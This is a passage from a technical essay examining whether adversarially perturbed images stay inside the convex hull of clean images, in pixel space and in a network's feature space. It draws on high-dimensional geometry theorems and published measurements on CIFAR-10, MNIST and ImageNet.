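Gorban and Tyukin also cover points in a cube whose coordinates are independent, which is closer to pixel values on a fixed scale, but their guarantee is much weaker there. For points with 3,072 independent coordinates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives a 99% probability that all the points are vertices only for sets of up to about ten points. They describe the estimate as far from optimal, and in their simulations with 20,000 points per cube, separation was much more common than guaranteed by the formula.

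*General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) proves a theorem that allows points to depend on one another and to have distributions far from uniform. In 200 dimensions, for example, the probability density can be up to 9.7 × 10^24 times the uniform density, and 8.2 million points are still all vertices of their convex hull with 99% probability. The theorem does not cover distributions that pack much of their probability into regions of extremely small volume.

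This exclusion matters for photographs, which are thought to lie near a data manifold with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions. Grechuk and colleagues warn against counting attributes instead of dimensions, because points on a straight line are one-dimensional however many coordinates describe them. If photographs had fewer than about 38 dimensions in the relevant sense, even the bound for a ball would not guarantee that 50,000 of them are all vertices.

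The relevant dimension, though, is that of the affine span. The convex hull of points on a straight line has at most two vertices, but if 50,000 points lie on a circle, all of them are vertices of their hull, although a circle is also one-dimensional. Balestriero and colleagues tested this difference in simulations. They sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that winds around a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron to any dimension), so that the curve's affine span grew with the simplex. The sample size needed to keep a fixed chance that a new point would fall in the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the span. When they instead confined Gaussian points to a four-dimensional flat space and placed it in spaces of increasing dimension, the sample size needed stayed the same.

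Photographs also vary much more in some directions than in others. Overall brightness, for example, differs far more between images than the finest detail does. For a Gaussian cloud, this doesn't affect which points are vertices, because stretching a space along fixed directions preserves convex combinations. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension*, therefore state their results for any Gaussian distribution with some variance in every direction. An image can leave the hull as easily along a direction with little variance as along any other, though it may end up only slightly outside.

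### What a small step does at a vertex

At every vertex x there is a supporting hyperplane, which touches the hull at x and has the whole hull on one side. This means there are coefficients a for which a · x is at least as large as a · y for every point y of the hull. If a perturbation δ has a · δ > 0, then a · (x + δ) is larger than a · y for every y in the hull, so the perturbed image is outside. Exactly half of all directions have a · δ > 0, so at least half of all directions lead out of the hull, however small the step. Cutting the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 1/255 along such a direction brings the attacked image closer to the hull but not inside it.

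At least half of all directions from x leave the hull, and the actual share is usually much higher. Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2017) use the tangent cone in *Absorption Probabilities for Gaussian Polytopes, and Regular Spherical Simplices*. Here, the tangent cone is the set of directions in which a short enough step from x stays in the hull, and its solid angle is the share of all directions it contains. At the corner of an equilateral triangle, this share is 60° out of 360°, or 1/6. At the corner of a regular tetrahedron, their formula gives 1/8 + (3/4π) · arcsin(−1/3), or about 4.4%.

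At the corner of a d-dimensional cube where every coordinate is 0, a step stays inside only if it lowers no coordinate. Each coordinate of a random direction is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the share of directions that point inward is 2^−d. That share is 1/4 for a square, 1/8 for an ordinary cube, about 0.1% in ten dimensions and about 10^−925 in 3,072 dimensions.

These shapes are more regular than any set of photographs, but irregular ones behave similarly. Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2018), in *Angles of the Gaussian Simplex*, proved that if d + 1 Gaussian points form a simplex in d dimensions, the share of directions that lead inward from a corner is on average the same as for the regular simplex. One step in their proof also helps to picture larger sets. Projecting the hull along a direction δ flattens it by one dimension. Exactly one of δ and −δ leads inward if x lands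 inside the outline of the flattened hull, and neither does if x lands on the outline, apart from rare directions that run exactly along a face.

Projecting the Gaussian cloud of 50,000 points along one direction leaves 3,071 dimensions. The projected x is still about 55 from the centre, while the other points reach only about 4.2 along the line from the centre through x, so x stays on the boundary of the projected hull for nearly every direction. Roughly, the probability that a given other point reaches as far as x along this line is at most ½ · 2^(−3071/2). Summed over the 49,999 other points, this puts the expected share of directions that lead from x into the hull below 10^−457, so a random perturbation would practically never point inward.

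Moving straight towards another image stays in the hull, but a Gaussian point that moves this way usually doesn't reach the interior. Donoho and Tanner showed that in high dimensions every segment between two points of the cloud is an edge of the hull, and that larger groups of points span faces. Their estimate of the group size for n points in d dimensions is d/(2e · log(n/d)), or roughly 200 for 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions. The midpoint between two such points is therefore still on the boundary and has a supporting hyperplane, so at least half of all further steps again lead out of the hull.

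### Batches and the affine span

When the hull comes from a batch, a stronger argument applies that needs no probability distribution for the images. A batch of 1,000 images spans at most 999 dimensions. Gorban and Tyukin (2018) note in *Blessing of dimensionality* that up to d + 1 points in general position in d dimensions are the vertices of a simplex. Every image in the batch is therefore a vertex, unless one of them lies in the affine span of others. As with the batch of 128, a generic perturbation moves an image in the remaining 2,073 directions, which an attack that stays in the hull cannot do.

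The component outside the span is usually large. Suppose an attack moved each of the 3,072 colour values up or down by 8/255 at random. The perturbation would have an L2 length of 1.74. By Pythagoras, this splits into a component of about 0.99 within the span and one of about 1.43 at right angles to it. The attacked image would then be at least that far from the hull, however the images are arranged within their 999 dimensions.

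With all 50,000 training images, the affine span can be the whole of pixel space, and this argument no longer applies. Writing an attacked image as an affine combination of the training images requires 50,000 weights that satisfy 3,073 equations, one for each colour value and one for the sum of the weights. If the training images span the space, these equations have solutions for any image, even pure noise or a photograph from a different dataset, with 46,927 degrees of freedom left over. The attacked image is in the hull only if some solution has no negative weights. When the clean image is a vertex, the supporting hyperplane shows that for at least half of all perturbation directions, every solution contains a negative weight.

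### Where there is room inside the hull

The hull of a large dataset isn't small, and an image near its centre can be perturbed somewhat without leaving it. For a Gaussian cloud, Wendel's formula gives the probability that the hull contains the centre. Kabluchko and Zaporozhets recover it as a special case of their results on Gaussian hulls. In 3,072 dimensions, the hull of 1,000 points never contains the centre, the hull of 6,144 points contains it half the time, and the hull of 50,000 points fails to contain it with a probability below 10^−10,000. Even with 50,000 points, a point that starts at the centre and moves in a typical direction leaves the hull within a distance of about 4.2, less than 8% of the distance from the centre to a typical point of the cloud.

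In the Gaussian model, an image inside the convex hull of the others would typically have to be less than a thirteenth as far from the average image as the others are, once every direction has been scaled to the same variance. Real datasets may contain some images like this. A blurred photograph with low contrast has almost no fine detail, so its coordinates are near average in many directions. A sharp photograph of a patterned object is much more likely to be a vertex. The theorems therefore give good reason to expect most clean images to be vertices, but they can't show that all of them are, so the positions of real test images have to be measured.

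An attack computes its direction from a model trained on these same images, and it looks for directions that make one class resemble another. Because these directions aren't random, the bound of 10^−457 on the inward share doesn't bound the probability that a real attack stays in the hull. Still, the cone is so narrow that there would have to be a specific reason for an attack to point into it. The general idea that small changes keep an image among its neighbours isn't such a reason, because it applies equally to δ and −δ, and at most one of these can lead inward from a vertex.

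### The condition that would rescue the assumption

Suppose that an attack changes the clean image xᵢ to xᵢ + δ. If the result is a convex combination of the clean images, subtracting xᵢ from both sides gives

δ = Σ cⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ), summed over the other clean images, with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and a total of at most 1.

The coefficients cⱼ are the weights on the other images, and the weight on xᵢ itself is the remainder, 1 − Σcⱼ. Conversely, any perturbation of this form keeps the image in the hull. If only the direction matters, the coefficients just have to be nonnegative, because a short enough step keeps their sum at or below 1.

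In the triangle with corners A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4), the differences B − A and C − A are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The perturbation (0.1, 0.2) from A is 0.025 times the first difference plus 0.05 times the second, so it stays inside the triangle. The perturbation (0.1, −0.05) is half as long, but its coefficient on the second difference is −0.0125, so it leaves the triangle.

For photographs, each difference xⱼ − xᵢ is a fade from the attacked image towards another one. To stay in the hull, an attack can combine any number of these fades, but it cannot fade away from an image unless other fades produce the same change. For example, it could blend a cat slightly with forty dogs, giving each dog a weight of a thousandth. In a Gaussian cloud, those 41 points would still span a face, so the attacked image would be on the boundary of the hull. Adding a trace of noise in a random direction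 would then move it out of the hull at least half the time.

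## Distance to the hull in pixels, compared with the size of an attack

The theorems about random points suggest that a new photograph will fall outside the convex hull of a training set, but they don't give the distance. Yousefzadeh measured it for real images in January 2021. All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull of the 50,000 training images, and the same is true of all 10,000 MNIST test digits and the hull of their 60,000 training digits. The distances matter because an attack can't bring a test image inside the hull if the image is farther from the hull than the attack's budget.

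### How far outside the test images are

When colour values run from 0 to 255, the hull of the CIFAR-10 training images has a diameter (the largest distance between two training images) of 13,621. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report that the closest test image is about 1% of the diameter from the hull, or about 136, and that the average distance is 10%, or about 1,360. The farthest test image is about 3,500 from the hull.

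Percentages of the diameter make distances to the hull look smaller than they are, because the diameter is close to the largest possible distance between two images. That maximum is 255 × √3072, or about 14,134, the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. The average test image is 1,360 from the hull, about twice the distance between the two closest training images, which are 701 apart. The average distance between two training images is 4,838. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, a distance of 1,360 is a change of about 25 levels per value, roughly three times the attack budget of 8.

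A change of this size visibly degrades an image. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each test image with the nearest point of the hull, a trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. Most of the replacements look vague, and a person would struggle to classify them without seeing the originals.

Photographs are still much closer to the hull than noise is. Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values of all training and test images, and found that the shuffled test images were also outside the shuffled training hull, and farther from it. He calls their distances "orders of magnitude larger", which can't be literally true, because even ten times the average distance for real test images would almost equal the largest distance possible in this space. He also found that points drawn at random from the whole colour range are farther out still. Such a point lies about 4,080 from the centre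 of the range, and 50,000 others extend only about 310 from the centre in its direction, so its distance from their hull can be estimated at roughly 3,770 to 4,080. This is about three times the average for real test images, and the factor for shuffled images should be smaller.

The same method can also find points inside a hull. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick applied it to the FICO dataset, a table of credit data, 46% of the test cases were inside the training hull. The rest were outside by an average of only 1.5% of the diameter.

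### Thirty measurements are enough to put most images outside

In October 2021, Balestriero and colleagues started with a few pixels per image and added more, using MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In one series, they kept only a patch at the centre of each image and enlarged it step by step. In the other, they smoothed the whole image and shrank it, first to a few pixels and then to larger sizes. In both series, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and became negligible long before the images reached their full size. The largest versions had 147 dimensions, which is 19% of an MNIST image, 5% of a CIFAR image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image.

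These results carry over to full images without extrapolating the curves. If a set of weights reproduces a whole test image from the training images, the same weights reproduce its central patch from their central patches. An image whose patch is outside the hull of the training patches is therefore also outside the hull of the full training images. The same argument covers smoothing and shrinking, because each pixel of the smoothed or shrunken image is a fixed weighted sum of pixels in the original.

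It also covers an experiment that Balestriero and colleagues present as a test of embeddings. They multiplied the pixels by random coefficients to obtain 512 linear measurements of each image, then picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. The share of test images inside the training hull was as follows:

| Dataset | 10 measurements | 20 measurements | 30 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% | 12% | 0% |
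| CIFAR | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 48% | 22% |

With only 30 measurements, 85% of the CIFAR test images are outside the hull, and adding more cannot lower that figure. Yousefzadeh found that the test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10 also stayed outside the hull when he kept only a small subset of their wavelet coefficients (the outputs of filters that respond to edges and textures). These coefficients are also linear measurements, so this result is stronger than the one for pixels.

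Balestriero and colleagues attribute the different rates of decline to the affine span. For the same number of pixels, MNIST patches need the most directions to capture nearly all their variation, and ImageNet patches the fewest.

### Later repetitions

Filippozzi and colleagues independently confirmed the MNIST result. They ran several algorithms on all 10,000 test digits and found that every digit lies outside the training hull. Two of the algorithms proved this in 12 to 13 minutes on a laptop, while computing the exact distances took almost nine hours.

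Nobody seems to have independently recalculated the CIFAR-10 distances in published work, although the patch experiments support the claim that the images are outside the training hull. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that the test images of CIFAR-100 and some medical datasets are also outside their training hulls, but the distances come from the same line of work. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still relies on the 2021 result of Balestriero and colleagues when it discusses whether networks interpolate.

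*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) tests whether CIFAR-10 training cats can be rebuilt as convex combinations of all 5,000 training dogs, and dogs from all the cats, and finds that neither class can reproduce the other. It also notes that the 2021 result, which places test images outside the training hull, doesn't prove that a training image is outside the hull of the other training images. That is strictly correct, but if the training and test images come from the same source, a training image should be about as likely to fall inside the hull of the others as a test image is. None of the 10,000 test images fell inside, so that probability is unlikely to be above about 0.03%.

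### What a budget of 8/255 can reach

For an image with 3072 values, an L∞ budget of 8/255 limits the L2 length of a change to about 1.74, or about 443 (8 × √3072) on the 0–255 scale. If a test image is farther than this from the training hull, no such attack on any model can move it inside. The average test image is three times this distance from the hull.

In *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) describes the distances as resembling a normal distribution, so we can roughly estimate how many test images lie within 443 of the hull. Among 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the lowest and highest are typically about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean. The closest test image therefore implies a standard deviation of about 320, and the farthest implies about 560. With a standard deviation of 320, 0.2% of the test images would be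 within 443 of the hull; with 560, 5% would be. So between 95% and 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images are probably too far away for the attack to reach the hull. This estimate depends on the distances being close to normally distributed, since the average and maximum alone guarantee only about 30%.

Even 443 is generous to the attack. Let D be the distance from a test image x to the hull, and let a be the direction from x to the nearest hull point, scaled to length 1. Every point y of the hull satisfies a · (y − x) ≥ D, so a perturbation δ that brings the image inside must satisfy

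a · δ ≥ D.

If no colour value changes by more than 8, the left side is at most 8 times the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. This limit reaches 443 only if the path to the hull changes every value by an equally large amount. If the entries of a follow a bell curve, the limit drops to about 354. Yousefzadeh's examples show that the path mostly alters the object in the picture, so the changes are uneven and the limit for many images may be lower still.

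To enter the hull, an attack would also have to use its limited perturbation to move the image there, although it is designed to raise the loss. A perturbation that randomly adds or subtracts 8 at every value typically moves the image only about 8 units along the direction to the hull, and is as likely to move it away as towards it. Even the closest test image would have to move about 136 units to reach the hull. Real attacks aren't random, and accuracy falls to 33% at the nearest hull points, which gives some reason to think that moving towards the hull raises the loss. Still, to reach the hull from that closest image, an attack of length 443 would need a cosine of at least 0.31 with the direction to the hull, where 1 means aligned and 0 means at right angles.

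The gap is wider for attacks with an L2 budget. Wang and colleagues give 8/255 for their L2 attack. If that is a limit on the L2 length, the attack can move an image by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, which is too little to bring any CIFAR-10 test image into the training hull.

### When the hull includes the original image

These comparisons use test images and a hull of training images. In Wang and colleagues' version of the assumption, each image starts in the hull, so the comparison with 443 does not refute it. However, the measured distances still restrict the directions in which an attack can move.

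Suppose we add one test image x to the training set and then attack it. The earlier condition for staying in the hull, that δ is a combination of fades towards the other images, then becomes

δ = t(y − x),

where y is a point of the training hull and t, between 0 and 1, is the total weight on the training images.

Since y is at least D away from x, t is at most the length of δ divided by D. For the average test image and a perturbation of length 443, this bound is about a third, so the attacked image must be at least two-thirds the original.

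The direction of δ is restricted too. The step from x to y covers at least D along a and is at most 14,134 long, so the cosine between δ and a must be at least D/14,134, which is about 0.096 for the average test image. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 0.018. A value of 0.096 is more than five standard deviations out, and about one random direction in 20 million reaches it. For the closest test image, the threshold is only about 0.01, which hardly restricts the direction.

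If a PGD-perturbed image fails this test, it is outside the enlarged hull, however small the perturbation. An image that passes may still be outside, because the test uses only one of many supporting hyperplanes at x. The calculation uses the training images in place of the other attacked images. A set of 10,000 test images is smaller and comes from the same source, so the distances to its hull should usually be at least as large as the distances to the training hull.

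### MNIST with a budget of 0.3

For MNIST, a common L∞ budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the L2 length of a perturbation is at most 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, much larger than the CIFAR-10 budget. The variances of the MNIST pixels add up to about 52.7, so a digit typically lies about √52.7, or 7.3, from the average training digit. The average digit is in the hull, so a typical test digit is less than 7.3 from the hull, which is below the maximum perturbation length of 8.4.

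The length comparison thus rules out very little on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, an average distance of 4,838 between images corresponds to a distance of about 3,420 from the average image, and the attack budget of 443 is only 13% of that distance.

The finer test, which uses the sum of the absolute values of a, could still show that an attack can't bring some digits into the hull. If the nearest hull point differs from a digit by equal amounts at 100 pixels and nowhere else, an attack can move the digit at most 0.3 × √100 = 3 in that direction, so it can't reach the hull if the digit is more than 3 away. But without the individual directions and distances, we can't tell how many digits the test would rule out. An attack on MNIST may be large enough to bring many test digits into the hull.

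### Border pixels that are always black

For MNIST, it can be much simpler to show that an attacked image has left the hull. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images. These include the training set, so at least those 65 pixels are zero in every training image. By the range test for single pixels, brightening any of them by any amount puts the image outside the hull, even if it started as a training image.

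FGSM raises a pixel by the full 0.3 whenever that increases the loss, however slightly. It can't darken a black pixel, so it either brightens each of these 65 pixels or leaves it unchanged. If the direction at each pixel were a coin toss, the chance that FGSM would brighten none of them would be 2^−65, or about 3 in 10^20. Brightening half of them would put the image at least 1.7 from the hull.

In a network where each pixel has its own weights, training on clean digits doesn't fit the weights of border pixels that are always zero, because the update to a weight is proportional to its pixel's value. These weights keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if the training method penalises large weights. Adversarial training includes images with brightened border pixels, so it can make the network less sensitive to them. FGSM still changes these pixels by a full step unless the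 gradient is exactly zero.

A robust network might learn to ignore faint border pixels completely, which would make their gradient zero. The final image would still be outside the hull if PGD started from a random point within the budget, as it often does. The random start brightens about half of the 65 pixels, and with a zero gradient, later steps don't change them.

An attacker can leave these border pixels unchanged and lose little, since 719 pixels remain and the maximum L2 length falls only from 8.4 to about 8.0. The border pixels therefore don't rule out a successful attack that stays in the hull. They are still evidence against the assumption as a description of ordinary attacks, which are free to change them.

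The range test on single pixels is uninformative for CIFAR-10. Its photographs fill the whole frame, and with 50,000 of them, a given pixel is likely to be almost black in some and almost white in others, so showing that an attacked photograph is outside the hull requires the full membership test.

### The test on attacked images

No published study seems to run this test on attacked images in pixel space. The closest is *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022), which discusses whether attacks bring images closer to the training hull, but in a network's feature space.

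Computing time is probably not the obstacle, because Filippozzi and colleagues tested all the MNIST digits quickly. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) used the linear feasibility test described earlier in a study of 109 datasets. Testing the assumption as Wang and colleagues state it would mean attacking a set of images on an adversarially trained model, then using this test to check whether each attacked image lies in the hull of all the clean originals. The numerical tolerance would have to be small compared with the perturbation. Filippozzi and colleagues used a tolerance of a ten-thousandth of the distance to the farthest member of the set, which would be at most 1.4 on the CIFAR-10 scale. That is well below the 443 of a full L∞ attack, but an L2 attack of length 8 would need a stricter tolerance.

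## Whether attacks move images toward the hull in a network's feature space

Wang and colleagues measured the shrinkage in a hidden layer, so their proof can explain it only if attacked images are blends of clean ones in feature space. Studies of this mostly use the last hidden layer, because the final layer computes the class from those activations alone. Yousefzadeh reported in 2021 that test images generally lie outside the training hull in a trained network's internal layers too. A year later he published what seem to be the only measurements of how attacks change an image's distance to the hull.

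### Blends of images and blends of features

As the toy network with a single input showed, a point between two inputs can have features outside the hull of those inputs' features, because networks are only piecewise linear. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) describes how networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, input), divide pixel space into convex cells and act linearly within each one. If a blend combines images from the same cell, its features are the same weighted average of those images' features. Photographs of different objects usually activate different units and so lie in different cells. Averaging them can produce an image whose features are far from the average of the photographs' features.

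In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) moved from one CIFAR-10 image to another along the straight line of their pixel blends and recorded the features at each step. The convex hull of two points is the straight segment between them, so every blend was inside the two images' hull in pixel space. The features of the blends, however, followed a strongly curved path that left the hull in feature space. When he instead searched for images whose features were closer and closer to those of the second image, the first picture gradually morphed into the second, without the double-exposure effect of pixel averaging.

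### Where clean test images lie

Yousefzadeh used a standard 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with 64 features in its last hidden layer. All the test images lie outside the hull of the training images in this space, even though it has 48 times fewer dimensions than pixel space. Feature distances have their own scale, so he compared the distance to the hull with the distance to the nearest decision boundary:

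| Image | Distance to the training hull | Distance to the nearest decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| First test image, a cat | 0.508 | 2.546 |
| Second test image | 0.845 | 2.494 |
| Second test image after an attack | 0.640 | 0.0001 |
| Test image 732, a bird among parallel wires | 2.143 | 0.3745 |
| Test image 732 with the wires removed | 0.605 | 1.225 |

For 78.3% of the test images, the hull is closer than the nearest boundary. In pixel space, most images are instead very close to a boundary and far from the hull. The bird is among the other 21.7%. An attack that moved its features straight to the nearest boundary would move them 0.37 units, while the hull is more than two units away.

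Replacing test images with their nearest points in the hull cuts accuracy to 33% in pixel space but leaves it unchanged in feature space. In feature space, 78% of the training images that contribute to these nearest points have the same label as the test image, compared with only 27% in pixel space. For the first test image, the four largest contributors are all cats in feature space, but a cat, a car, a deer and a dog in pixel space.

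Separate hulls for each class can be used to classify test images about as accurately as the network does. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) assigned each CIFAR-10 test image to the class with the nearest hull, using a rotated copy of a residual network's features. This was correct for 94.40% of images, compared with 94.37% for the network itself. Test images are therefore usually outside the hull of their own class but closer to it than to any other.

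### How many features it takes to leave the hull

Balestriero and colleagues had tested feature space in 2021 with ResNet-18, which has 512 features in its last hidden layer. They used one version trained on ImageNet and another with random, untrained weights, and picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the training hull:

| Dataset | Trained, 10 features | Trained, 20 | Trained, 30 | Untrained, 10 features | Untrained, 20 | Untrained, 30 |
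|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% | 91% | 30% | 3% |

As with pixels, the shares for all 512 features cannot be higher than those for 30. The 14% for MNIST is uncertain, with a reported spread of 12 percentage points either way.

Training didn't bring CIFAR or ImageNet images into the hull. With 30 random linear measurements of the pixels, 15% of CIFAR test images and 22% of ImageNet test images were inside it, more than with 30 trained features. Balestriero and colleagues suggest that features behave more like Gaussian samples than pixels do.

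The columns for ten features suggest that a weaker version of the assumption might hold for a network's final scores. A ten-class network computes ten scores, and only the nine independent differences between them affect its answer. In nine dimensions, 50,000 clean images could plausibly surround most new ones. An attacked image would stay inside as long as no weighted sum of its scores became more extreme than in the clean set. This is most likely for a robust model, where a small attack budget changes the scores only moderately. Nobody seems to have measured this, and even if the weaker version held, it would leave 55 of the 64 dimensions in Yousefzadeh's feature space unconstrained.

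The dimension counts in *The Easy Path to Robustness* suggest that a robust model spreads its features over many more directions than an ordinary one. If the pattern in the table holds, more images should then fall outside the hull in the full feature space, yet the assumption is specifically about robust models.

### Closer to the hull and still outside

Yousefzadeh's 2022 paper reports that DeepFool and PGD move test images towards the training hull in feature space. This is the published result closest to the convex-hull assumption. In his worked example, an attack on the second test image changed the network's classification to "airplane" and reduced the image's distance to the hull from 0.845 to 0.640. The image was still outside the hull, at about three-quarters of its original distance.

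The attack moved the features mainly alongside the hull, from one class's region to another's, rather than towards it. Since the attack changed the class, the features must have crossed a decision boundary, so they moved at least 2.494. Their distance to the hull fell by 0.205, at most 8% of the distance they moved.

Some approach is to be expected from the geometry alone. If d(x) is the distance from a point x to the hull and y is any point in the hull, then moving a fraction t of the way from x to y gives

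d(x + t(y − x)) ≤ (1 − t) · d(x).

An attack that makes an image resemble an aeroplane to the network probably moves its features roughly towards those of the training aeroplanes, which are in the hull. This shortens the distance to the hull but doesn't necessarily reduce it to zero. Yousefzadeh argues in an appendix that it is unsurprising that attacks move images towards the training set, because they use a model that learned from it. This explanation is less precise, because it doesn't show why an attack couldn't use the same model to move images away from the hull.

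Moving test images all the way to the feature hull by the shortest route leaves accuracy unchanged. Movement toward the hull therefore can't fool the network alone, and the errors must come from the rest of the movement that an attack causes.

There is little evidence that attacks generally move images toward the hull. Yousefzadeh doesn't report the average change in distance to the hull or the proportion of images that moved closer. He names both DeepFool and PGD in the introduction but only DeepFool in the results, and he gives distances before and after an attack only for the second test image. In the appendix, he makes the stronger claim that examples from poisoning attacks, which plant altered images in the training data, lie inside the hull, but he gives no measurement for this either.

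He does give one figure for the whole test set, and it counts against the strict assumption. Every attacked test image was closer to a decision boundary than to the hull. A point inside the hull is at distance zero from it, and no distance can be smaller than zero, so the attacked images were all outside. They could have been only just outside, however. An image 0.0002 from the hull and 0.0001 from a boundary would fit this result.

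### The same example when the hull includes the original

These distances are measured to the hull of the training images. Wang and colleagues use a hull that includes the clean original, so the image starts at distance zero and can't get any closer. Finding that attacks move images toward the training hull therefore doesn't directly support their assumption.

The worked example can still be used to test it. Add the second test image x to the training set, and suppose that the attacked features are in the enlarged hull. They then have the form (1 − t)x + ty for some point y in the training hull. By the inequality above,

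0.640 ≤ (1 − t) · 0.845,

so t is at most 0.243. But the features moved at least 2.494, and this distance is t times the distance from x to y. The point y must therefore be at least 2.494/0.243, or about 10.3, from the original image.

A distance of 10.3 is large in this feature space. The images of the bird with and without its wires are 5.21 apart, which Yousefzadeh calls considerable. The first test image is between 2.5 and 3.9 from its boundaries with the nine other classes, so if those boundaries are about halfway to the other classes, their typical members are roughly 5 to 8 away. The hull might contain a point 10.3 away, but to reach it the attack would have had to move towards some of the most distant training features. The assumption is therefore doubtful for this image, but not ruled out. The test also uses an ordinary network and substitutes the training images for the other clean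 originals.

### A successful attack has to borrow from other classes

Suppose that a network has a linear last layer, as nearly all image classifiers do. It computes a score for each class k from the features φ,

z_k(φ) = a_k · φ + b_k,

and picks the class with the highest score. Let m(φ) = z_cat(φ) − z_dog(φ), which is positive when the cat score is higher. For any weights wⱼ that sum to one,

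m(Σ wⱼφⱼ) = Σ wⱼ m(φⱼ).

If the network classifies all the images in the blend as cats, every m(φⱼ) is positive. The weights are non-negative, so the left side is positive too. The same argument works for every other class in place of "dog", so the network also classifies the blend as a cat. Each class's region of feature space is therefore convex, which Tětková and colleagues state as a theorem.

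So a misclassified cat can't lie in the hull of the correctly classified cats. If its features are in the hull of the whole clean set, some weight must fall on images the network doesn't classify as cats. These could be other animals or vehicles, or cats the network already misclassifies.

The equation also shows how much weight. Suppose that the attacked cat is exactly on the boundary with "dog", where m = 0. Let s be the total weight on images with a higher dog score, and let −D be their weighted average of m. The other images have weight 1 − s and a weighted average of C. Then (1 − s)C = sD, so

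s = C/(C + D).

If the two groups lie equally deep on their own sides, C = D and s is one half. An attack that only just gets a cat classified as a dog would need about half its weight on images from the dog's side, and one that goes deeper into that side would need more.

In pixel space, by contrast, the average test image attacked at 8/255 can stay in the enlarged hull only if training images get at most about a third of the weight. So even if both hulls contained the attacked image, the weights would often have to differ. This is a further obstacle for a proof that combines images with one weight matrix W and then applies W to averages measured in a hidden layer.

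Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, also prove a converse, that if a point is outside the hull of a set of features, some linear classifier puts the whole set in one class and the point in another. The network's last layer doesn't have to be that classifier. For example, clean test images are outside the hull of their own class, but the network still classifies more than 90% of them correctly.

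The constraint does not cover every attacked image. Wang and colleagues count an image as adversarial even if the network still classifies it correctly, and such an image could lie within its own class's hull. The constraint also doesn't apply to an attacked image just outside the hull, because the nearest point in the hull could be a blend of images from its own class alone. Pixel space has no such constraint, since class regions there need not be convex and a blend of cat images can be misclassified.

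The constraint is only approximate in earlier layers. Tětková and colleagues took pairs of points that a network puts in the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the segment between them, and ran these through the remaining layers. They measured convexity by the share of these points that kept the class. They tested several networks, including data2vec, a vision transformer with 12 layers of 768 features, on which they used ImageNet images. Convexity was well above chance throughout the networks, generally rose after training on the class labels, and was complete at the last layer, as the theorem requires. The work dates from 2023 and appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025 (Jensen, 2025, *Peeking inside AI brains*).

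### Where PGD leaves the features

Yousefzadeh's attacked images lie almost exactly on a decision boundary because DeepFool stops there, whereas PGD continues past it. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked CIFAR-10 training images with ten PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. In networks with ordinary training, the attack moved the images' features close to the direction of another class's mean, while random noise of similar size barely moved them. If the attacked features were in the hull, they would be weighted averages of clean training features, and most of the weight would probably have to be on the wrong class.

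Su and colleagues trained their networks for 400 epochs, long enough for neural collapse, in which the training features of each class shrink towards a single point. With ten classes, the class means then form a regular simplex. In the ideal case, the hull of all the training features is this simplex, which has nine dimensions. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so an attacked image with any component in the other 503 directions would be outside the hull.

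Even within the nine dimensions, the simplex is narrow near its corners. Based on the positions of its faces, an attacked feature pointing 0.2 radians (about 11°) away from a class mean would be inside only if its length, measured from the simplex's centre, were at most 83% of the class mean's in the most favourable direction, or 36% in the least favourable. Su and colleagues found that the attacked features pointed close to the clean means but varied in length, so some could be inside the simplex and others outside. They did not test which were inside.

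Their adversarially trained networks are closer to what Wang and colleagues had in mind. In these networks, the clean and attacked training images formed the same simplex, so the attack no longer moved most images to another class. But the attacked features were more spread out around the corners than the clean ones. Even if both sets have the same centre at a corner, some of the attacked features are likely to fall outside the hull, beyond that corner. This agrees with the idea that robust training keeps attacked images near the hull but does not put them inside it.

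The results depend on the training method and the layer. Networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images, were also robust but didn't form the simplex. Test images didn't collapse to the corners either, and were more scattered after robust training than after ordinary training. In the early layers of ordinary networks, attacked images clustered about as tightly as clean ones. Assigning each attacked image to the nearest class mean in those layers was right about 40% of the time, although the full network got almost all of them wrong.

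### Newer vision models

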